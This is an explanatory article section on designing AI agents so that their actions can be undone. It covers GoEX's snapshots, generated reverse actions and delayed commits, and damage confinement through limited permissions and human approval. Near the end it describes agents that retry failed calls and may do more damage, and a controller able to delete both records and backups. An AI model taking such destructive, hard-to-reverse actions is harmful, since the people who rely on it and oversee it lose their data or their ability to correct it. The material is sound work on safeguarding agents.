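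Stopping the system also leaves things in whatever state they had reached. If the user switches off the household controller at two in the morning, the radiators may stay at their night setting and the car may stay half charged. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends designs that still partly work when something fails. In the house, the radiators could return to an ordinary thermostat and the car could charge as soon as someone plugs it in.

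### Three ways to undo

Checking an action's result is often easier than checking the action beforehand. Patil and colleagues compare this to baking, where you learn more from tasting the cake than from reading the recipe. GoEX therefore lets an agent act first and has a person judge the outcome, which is safe only if the person can reverse what the agent did when the outcome is bad. Patil and colleagues accept that for some work, such as an audit, the process matters more than the result.

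One way to undo the system's actions is to take a snapshot beforehand and restore it. GoEX does this for files with Git, a program that records successive versions of a folder. Git restores the files reliably, but it uses storage and covers only the folder where the user set it up.

A second way is to reverse each action. When the agent proposes an action, GoEX looks for a matching reverse action in a table, and if there is none, it has the language model write one. It then records whether the reversal worked, so that the model should be wrong at most once about each kind of action. One mistake is still enough to lose a file that has no other copy. GoEX can test a reversal beforehand, but copying a large database for the test takes a lot of resources, so the model creates a small one to test on instead. If the model has overlooked something in the real database, it may well leave the same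 thing out of the test database.

The third way is to delay the change. A database can prepare a set of changes and hold them until the user confirms them or discards them all. This guarantees that nothing takes effect early, but other users may have to wait in the meantime. The database can also make a task all-or-nothing, so that a failure at the fourth step doesn't leave the changes from the first three in place.

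Snapshots work badly where several people share the same records. If the gym had restored last night's waiting list, the stranger would have got the place back, but everyone who joined this morning would have lost theirs. The gym could have avoided this by reversing only the cancellation, if the software had allowed it.

Patil and colleagues present a design and do not report how often its reversals succeed.

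### What a household can take back

| Action | Can the household undo it? | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling a bedroom to 15 degrees | Yes, within hours | One cold night |
| Putting off charging the car | Yes, until there is too little time left | Nothing, if someone notices in time |
| Unlocking the front door | The lock, yes | Whatever happened while it was open |
| Deleting the heating records | Only if there is a copy | Nothing, or a permanent gap |
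| Sending a message | Not once somebody has read it | A correction may help |
| Making someone miss a journey | No | At best a later journey |

Cases in the second row move to the last row as time passes. In the earlier example, a car with 10 percent charge needed about four hours and 17 minutes to reach 60 percent. If it must be ready at 7:00, the household has until 2:43 in the morning to reverse a decision not to charge it. Someone who checks the result at breakfast is too late, even though nothing irreversible seemed to happen overnight.

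A delay before an irreversible action helps only if somebody checks the action during the delay. Suppose the agent holds every message before sending it, and the user checks the agent at random moments, once an hour on average. A ten-minute delay gives the user about a 15% chance of seeing the message in time. A two-hour delay raises this to about 86%, but the message may be useless by the time it is sent.

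When undoing or delaying an action can't make it safe, Patil and colleagues fall back on "damage confinement", limiting access so that the worst outcome is bearable. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or might risk a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to a bank account. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly advises organisations to classify actions by their likely impact and reversibility, and to require a person's approval where a mistake would have serious consequences. The designers should make this classification, not the agent. Software can enforce some of it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions POLAR, a system that blocks an agent's calls when their effects are hard to reverse.

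### Leaving the repair to the agent

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that an agent can be relied on to clean up after itself, at least if it runs on a small language model. When an agent's call to a tool fails, the failure normally stays in the text that the model reads before its next step. In every model tested, this record raised the probability that the model would write the same call again, and an instruction not to repeat it did not help.

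The experiment concerned failed calls, not damage, and larger models may do better. But repair often begins with a failed attempt, and *Feedback That Backfires* warns that an agent that tries new calls after several failures may do more damage than one that gets stuck. It is safer to have a fixed program restore the earlier state and to limit how many attempts the agent may make.

That program needs a copy the agent can't change or delete. The Australian Signals Directorate wants a person to review any request to delete logs, and the same precaution makes sense for backups. If the controller's credentials give it access to both the folder of heating records and the backup folder, one mistaken command can delete both.
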